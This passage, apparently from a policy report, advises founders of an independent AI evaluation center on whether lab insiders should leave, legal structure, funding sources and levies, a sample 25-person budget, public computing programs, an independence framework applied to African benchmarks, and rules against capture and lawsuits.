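There is some evidence that insiders can speak up and influence their employers. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a revolt within OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, senior staff who remained there publicly endorsed his warning. But OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the same time, a reminder that a company can end this kind of influence whenever it likes.

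Whether someone should leave depends a lot on the job. A person who can delay a release after a failed safety test has power that no outside center could offer. Someone whose research mainly makes a chatbot more pleasant to use is easier to replace and may achieve more elsewhere. Both sides of the argument rely on a guess about how much worse the replacements would be, which nobody has measured.

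If every worried employee followed Bengio's advice and left at the same time, outside oversight would suffer, because embedded evaluators would have fewer candid people to interview and regulators would have fewer potential whistleblowers. But if nobody left, independent centers would have to study the largest models with hardly any staff who had worked on one.

Benton chose a middle course by leaving Anthropic for an organization that examines AI companies. A center that hires such people would need the same rules on owning shares and on recent employers as a government whistleblower office. A lawyer should also read new hires' confidentiality agreements before they start.

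## Setting up and paying for an independent research center

A founder should decide what the center will study before looking for money, because a funder who joins before that decision usually gets a say in it. The next steps are to arrange a legal home, funding, computers, access to models, and rules that protect the staff from pressure and lawsuits.

### Mission and disciplines

The best mission for an independent center is to work on a problem that more research would help solve. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list the AI safety research that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries consider most urgent. They describe the science on AI-generated sexual images of children as fairly mature and see standardization and adoption as the main obstacles, so a new laboratory would add little. On mental health, they call for real-world trials that introduce a product gradually, as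 in clinical research. A developer could run such a trial on its own chatbot, but it would have a financial interest in the result.

The contributors included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list is therefore a good guide to what experts agree on, but it may leave out topics that companies would prefer nobody studied.

A center that studies how chatbots affect teenagers and patients over several years might have a staff of 25: 12 computer scientists, engineers and statisticians; seven specialists in psychology, medicine, social science and law; three people to run the computers and security; and three to manage the center. The founding document should name the subject and require the board to publish its reasons for any change of subject.

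### Legal home

A university can give a center an ethics board, lawyers, students and a recognized name. It can also close the center, even if donors are willing to pay for it. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, was one of the first academic groups to study the dangers of advanced AI. According to the institute, Oxford's philosophy faculty barred it from fundraising and hiring starting in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024.

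An independent nonprofit controls its own hiring and fundraising, but it has to buy its own insurance and legal advice and may not qualify for some public programs. The safest arrangement for a center with permanent staff is probably a nonprofit with its own board and a written agreement with a university covering ethics review, students and shared computing. No funder should appoint more than one board member, and nobody who works for an AI developer should sit on the board.

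### Who can cut off the money

| Source | Who can end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Government grant | The agency, or the legislature through its budget | Normally at the end of the grant; in the United States, sometimes within days |
| Endowment | Nobody outside, once the center owns the money | Years, through bad investments or overspending |
| Philanthropic grant | The donor | At renewal, often after one or two years |
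| Levy on developers | The legislature or a court | Usually a year or more |
| Pooled industry fund | The member companies together, or the fund's managers | At the next round of contributions or grants |
| Free credits from a developer | That developer | The same day |

**Government grants** pay for work that no donor or company wants, but they are less secure than they look. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) began canceling active grants on subjects the new administration opposed, including research on misinformation. The White House's senior science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

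Applying for funding also takes staff and time. Allen and Taufer describe a $293 million AI-for-science program at the Department of Energy that opened in March 2026, with a first deadline about six weeks later. A new center with no grant office would struggle to find partners and prepare a budget in that time.

**An endowment** is the most secure source of funding and the hardest to get, because a donor has to give up control of a very large sum at once. If the gift consists of shares in an AI developer, the center should sell them immediately, because otherwise its own reports could reduce its income.

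**Philanthropic grants** are quicker to get than public money but usually short. Coefficient Giving's AI governance program typically pays $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to *Request for Proposals*. A center can depend less on any one donor by combining several. FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety laboratory, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five main supporters, including Coefficient Giving and the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers support through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A center should also publish each funder's share, because a list of names does not show how much the center depends on each one.

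**A levy** is a charge developers must pay by law. American public companies already pay one to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to check AI auditors. A company can't stop paying because it dislikes a report, but it can challenge the levy in court. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fees the European Commission had charged Meta and TikTok for supervision under the Digital Services Act, because the Commission had set the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in force for up to a year to let the Commission correct the mistake.

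**A pooled industry fund** works best if the companies pay in without choosing the projects. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has used this model to study air pollution since 1980, with money from vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 2000 its reanalysis supported two earlier studies linking fine particles to early death, a result that many in industry had disputed. The government's share helped, because the institute would have stayed open if a company had stopped paying.

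Free credits can support a single study, but relying on them for a permanent program is risky. Adan and colleagues compared the published terms of the credit programs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. None of the programs renews credits automatically, so researchers have to reapply, and none has public rules on what recipients may publish. Researchers therefore cannot know whether a critical paper will affect their next application.

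### The largest programs in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, has by far the most money. It promised at least $1 billion in grants over a year, but that sum also covers disease research, economic opportunity and community programs (Almeida, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants for Health, AI Safety*). The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists the safety of AI models as one of four areas, and the foundation says it will support independent testing. Its longer-term commitment is $25 billion for health and AI resilience, but it had not said how quickly it would spend the money, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*.

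A foundation whose wealth depends on OpenAI would be an awkward main funder for a center that tests ChatGPT. The foundation could more easily support work on other subjects, or give to a fund where someone else picks the recipients.

The Alignment Project comes close to that arrangement. The UK AI Security Institute created it in July 2025 and has announced 60 grants and £27 million in total support for alignment research, which aims to make AI follow human intent. Backers include Canadian and British public bodies, philanthropies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI added $7.5 million, which Renaissance Philanthropy administers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). No single company can end the project. But it funds alignment research, so a center studying chatbots' effects on teenagers would need another funder.

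The AI Safety Fund is smaller. In one round it gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, including Apollo Research and the California Institute of Technology, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The average grant was a little over $450,000, which is enough to fund a project but not an institution.

### A yearly budget for 25 staff

Founders can use this formula to estimate what the center will cost:

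*Yearly budget = 1.1 × (staff × average salary × 1.3 + GPU hours × hourly price + model queries + secure facilities + legal reserve)*

The 1.3 adds 30 percent to salaries for benefits and payroll taxes. The 1.1 adds 10 percent for everything else, such as outside experts, payments to study participants, accounting and travel.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 25 × $170,000 × 1.3 | $5,525,000 |
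| GPU hours | 64 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $4 | $2,242,560 |
| Model queries | 10 million short conversations and 40,000 agent tasks | $800,000 |
| Secure facilities | Offices, a locked testing room and security checks | $1,000,000 |
| Legal reserve | Payment into a fund that stops at $3 million | $750,000 |
| Everything else | 10 percent of the above | $1,031,756 |
| **Total** | | **$11,349,316** |

**Staff.** The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of computer and information research scientists at about $141,000 in May 2024. The budget sets average pay roughly a fifth higher to allow for pay increases since then and competition from industry. This is still far below what leading developers pay.

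**GPU hours.** Sixty-four GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each have about five terabytes in total. That is enough to retrain an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which a typical academic can't do with four GPUs. The price of $4 per GPU-hour is an assumption, and rental prices vary widely by provider and contract, so a founder should replace it with a real quote.

**Model queries.** Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Claude Opus 4.5 when it released the model in November 2025. At those prices, a conversation with 1,000 tokens each way costs three cents, so the 1,000-conversation study of medical advice described earlier would cost about $30. An agent task in which the model reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $12.50. Newer models may cost more, so the center should check prices before each study.

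The figures for facilities and the legal reserve are planning estimates that aren't based on market prices. The cost of the testing room depends mostly on whether a developer will let the center hold confidential material there, and the right size for the reserve depends on how often the center expects to name companies in its reports.

Salaries affect the total more than GPU prices do. Doubling GPU prices would raise the budget to about $13.8 million, while doubling the average salary to compete with developers would raise it to about $17.4 million.

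Current grants are also poorly suited to a permanent center. To cover the total, the center would need six of Coefficient Giving's largest typical grants at the same time, and would have to replace them every year or two. An endowment that paid out 4 percent a year would have to be about $284 million to cover the same total.

### What a levy would raise

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported in November. A levy of 0.1 percent would have raised:

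*$17,000,000,000 × 0.001 = $17,000,000*

One quarter's levy on one developer would fund the center for about 18 months. A full year at the same revenue would raise $68 million, enough to run about six such centers for that year, so a levy to fund only one could be as low as 0.017 percent.

The law would have to define the levy carefully, because a levy on profit would have raised nothing from Anthropic, which had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. The EU's supervisory fee has this weakness, since it cannot exceed 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income. A levy on revenue avoids the problem, and a $17 million levy would have increased Anthropic's operating loss by only 3 percent. But a revenue levy would be harder on a small developer with high costs, which is a reason to exempt companies below a certain size.

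Revenue can also change quickly. A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, and the same levy would have raised $1.4 million. A center that hired as fast as its income grew would have to lay off staff if the AI market shrank. The levy should therefore go into a trust that pays the center a fixed amount under a five-year agreement and saves the rest.

Banks and drug companies already pay fees toward their own supervision, so a levy on developers would not be unusual, though they would object to paying for research designed to find fault with them. A more serious concern is that politicians might threaten to repeal the levy after a report they disliked. A five-year agreement would give the center time to find other money.

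### Public computing

Free public computing could cut the center's budget by up to a fifth. The United States, Britain and the EU all have programs that provide it, but each program has limits for a center that tests commercial AI.

#### The United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects researchers and teachers with computing, data and models. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and it reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center in San Diego (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That is $7 million a year, less than the budget for 25 staff. The award pays for coordination and support. It does not cover research or new hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

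The computers come from other federal programs, universities and more than 25 private partners. The private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). A center that tests OpenAI's models should therefore ask for time on a publicly owned machine. NSF has announced a separate $100 million program for state and regional AI computing hubs.

An independent testing project would fit NAIRR's stated goals, which include making AI more secure, trustworthy and easier to interpret. NAIRR's long-term future is less certain. FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* reported that Congress had not authorized a full-scale version when NSF first offered the operations award.

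#### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free access to supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. The government has committed £1 billion to expand it at least twentyfold by 2030, according to *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026).

The largest new project is a £750 million supercomputer. In its *Expression of Interest* (2026), the science and technology ministry (DSIT) budgets £150 million for new kinds of chips, £250 million for further specialized hardware, and £350 million for established hardware and the data center. It expects the first part to open in early 2028 and the full service in the 2029–30 financial year.

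DSIT will decide who can use the machine, although another organization will host it. The same ministry runs the AI Security Institute, which dropped bias from its priorities in 2025. There is no sign that DSIT refuses computing time for research on bias, but a center that depended on AIRR could lose computing time for that research if DSIT made the same change there.

#### The European Union

The EU has committed €2.6 billion to 19 AI Factories, which give researchers and companies access to supercomputers, according to Agence Europe's *Six new AI factories added to Europe's artificial intelligence development network* (2025). EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* accepts applications from scientific users whether or not a public program funds them, so a privately funded center could apply. High demand may limit access.

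A second program, RAISE, supports AI in science and was still a pilot at the end of August 2026. Its core is a €107 million series of research grants, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. RAISE is also due to spend €600 million on researchers' access to AI Gigafactories, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches RAISE to promote use of artificial intelligence in science*.

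The EU's AI Gigafactories do not exist yet. The EU plans up to seven, led by industry, with as much as €10 billion in EU and national funding. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU set a November 12 deadline for proposals and said it expected the winners to start operating within 18 months of their selection in early 2027. It has since extended the deadline, and the last date it lists is February 4, 2027. A center that opens next year should not count on a Gigafactory before late 2028.

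All three governments describe their programs mainly as support for scientific discovery and economic growth. A founder should apply with a specific study and an estimate of GPU hours, because a general plan to monitor the AI industry may not fit the selection criteria. None of the programs gives researchers access to a developer's unreleased models.

### Power, access, adequacy and independence

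A center can have a good budget and still depend on someone else for the one thing it can't replace. Adan and colleagues developed a framework for finding such weak points, which they call PAAI. It has four parts:

- **Power** has two sides. Design authority is control over what to test, how to test it and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, money and model access that the test needs.
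- **Access** covers the terms on which the evaluator can use those resources, including who qualifies, how long access lasts and whether it is renewable.
- **Adequacy** means that the test is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the system.
- **Independence** is the evaluator's ability to choose targets, publish, repeat the work and criticize a provider without risking its access.

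The framework was applied to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025. In four, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design. In five, Africans led the design but had no infrastructure of their own. In the other three, Africans led the design and controlled at least part of the infrastructure.

Only two of the twelve, Sunbird AI's grant-funded study of speech recognition and SAfriSenti, reached high independence. For SAfriSenti, South African universities collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages and tested how well models recognized the feelings in them. The team used university computers and paid for some cloud services. It had no special funding and relied on volunteers to label the tweets, which limited the project's size but gave no provider leverage over it.

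#### Why good design was not enough

Uhura is a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages. Masakhane, an African research community, designed it and had people translate the questions. The team tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' own interfaces, using free credits from OpenAI, where several co-authors worked. The team could publish its findings but could not look inside the models, and either company could have stopped the work by ending access. Adan and colleagues rated Uhura's independence as partial.

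AfroBench and IrokoBench, two larger language tests, got the same rating. IrokoBench depended on five short-term sources of money or computing. In every case where Africans led the design without controlling the infrastructure, the project was at most partly independent.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from how they define independence, because a team that has to borrow its computers can't score highly. The examples are still useful because they show where each team could be stopped.

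Computers alone don't solve the problem either. A team in Barcelona used a single consumer graphics card to test an AI system on ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. The hospitals could have afforded the card, but they had no documented part in designing or analyzing the test.

#### The national institutes' joint tests

Adan and colleagues also applied the framework to the national institutes' three joint tests, including the one in which another institute ran Kenya's tasks. The institutes that led each exercise also built the tools for analyzing the results. Kenya labeled answers in the second exercise and wrote ten tasks in the third, which gave it more say over the design, but it gained no documented control of the infrastructure.

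In the third exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the scoring model. The disagreement was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring method. The records are not enough to determine whether this division of work caused the errors.

#### Two funding models compared

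| | Free credits from a developer | A levy paid through a trust |
|---|---|---|
| Design authority | The center chooses the method, but the developer approves the project | The center chooses both |
| Infrastructure authority | Partial, because the developer can withdraw the credits | Held by the center for five years |
| Access | One project at a time, with a new application for the next | Steady for released products; unreleased models still need the developer's consent |
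| Adequacy | Enough to question a released product | Enough for GPUs, permanent specialists and repeat tests |
| Independence | Partial | High for released and open-weight models; partial for unreleased ones |

The framework probably overstates how much control a grant gives an evaluator. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because the donor can't normally take it back during the funded period. That was reasonable for Sunbird's 20 hours of computing, but a center with 25 employees also needs to know what happens when the grant ends. American government grants may not even last their full term, since NSF has canceled some early.

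### Access to models

The comparison also shows that money alone can't buy access to unreleased models. A center should accept a developer's offer of access when the terms are good, but plan its work so that it could survive losing that access. A sensible rule is to spend at least two-thirds of staff time on projects that could continue if every developer refused to cooperate.

The center should also pay for its queries, even when a developer offers them free. At $800,000 a year, queries are one of the cheaper items in the budget, and paying for them removes the developer's easiest way to punish a critical report, which is to withdraw free access. The developer could still close a paid account, so the center should get written permission for its testing before it starts. Each study of a commercial model should also include an open-weight model for comparison, because nobody can change or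 withdraw it halfway through.

### Rules against capture

A funder or developer can gain influence over a center without asking for a false result. These are four common ways this happens, with signs an outsider or board member could notice.

| What goes wrong | How it shows | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The center quietly drops a topic | A project disappears from the yearly plan without explanation | Publish the plan, and the reason for every canceled project |
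| A developer withdraws credits after criticism | Limits fall or a renewal fails soon after a report | Pay for queries, keep six months' query money in reserve and publish any change in access |
| Staff leave for developers | Researchers join a company soon after studying it | Staff report job talks at once and leave any project about that company |
| A funder reads drafts | Wording becomes milder between the draft and the final report | Funders see the report when the public does |

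The first rule needs some flexibility, because researchers often drop projects for good reasons. A two-sentence public explanation is enough to show whether a project was dropped because the experiment failed or because the topic made someone uncomfortable.

Staff departures are the hardest to control. California generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so a center there could not rely on one to keep its researchers from leaving for OpenAI. It can publish where departing researchers go, in general terms if they prefer, and have a colleague recheck any work they did on the new employer in their last year. It could also offer a payment to anyone who stays for five years, though few nonprofits could match a developer's offer.

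The rule on drafts should still allow fact-checking. A company the center has tested should get two weeks to point out errors, and the center should publish any changes it makes in response. If the company is also a funder, the two roles conflict, which is the best reason for the center never to take money directly from a developer whose products it studies.

The center should set fixed limits on some conflicts of interest. Staff and board members should own no shares in AI developers, and new employees should not work on anything involving a former employer for two years. No funder should provide more than a quarter of the budget, or about $2.8 million a year in this example. The levy trust could provide more, as long as the companies paying into it have no say over its grants.

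### Legal defense for staff

The center should promise in writing to pay for the legal defense of anyone it employs, including students and temporary staff, if they are sued over work it approved. The promise should continue after they leave. Insurance can cover part of the cost, but an insurer may exclude claims over published reports or refuse to renew after a dispute, so the center also needs its own reserve. It should choose a law firm before its first report comes out.

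The Stanford Internet Observatory shows why a research center needs money for legal defense as well as long-term funding. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, started it in 2019 to study the abuse of social media, including false claims about elections. Conservative activists sued, accusing its researchers of helping the government censor people, and a committee of the US House of Representatives demanded documents. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in June 2024 that the cases had cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees. By then Stamos had stepped down as director, research manager Renée DiResta's contract had ended, and the university had told other staff to look for new jobs.

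Stanford denied that it had dismantled the observatory because of outside pressure. It said the founding grants would soon run out and some of the work, including research on child safety, would continue. Both explanations may be true, since controversy makes it harder for a center to attract new donors when its first grants end. The $3 million reserve in the budget might have covered the legal bills, but it would not have replaced the grants. A founder should start looking for the second round of funding at least two years before the first ends, and preferably before publishing anything that could lead to a lawsuit.
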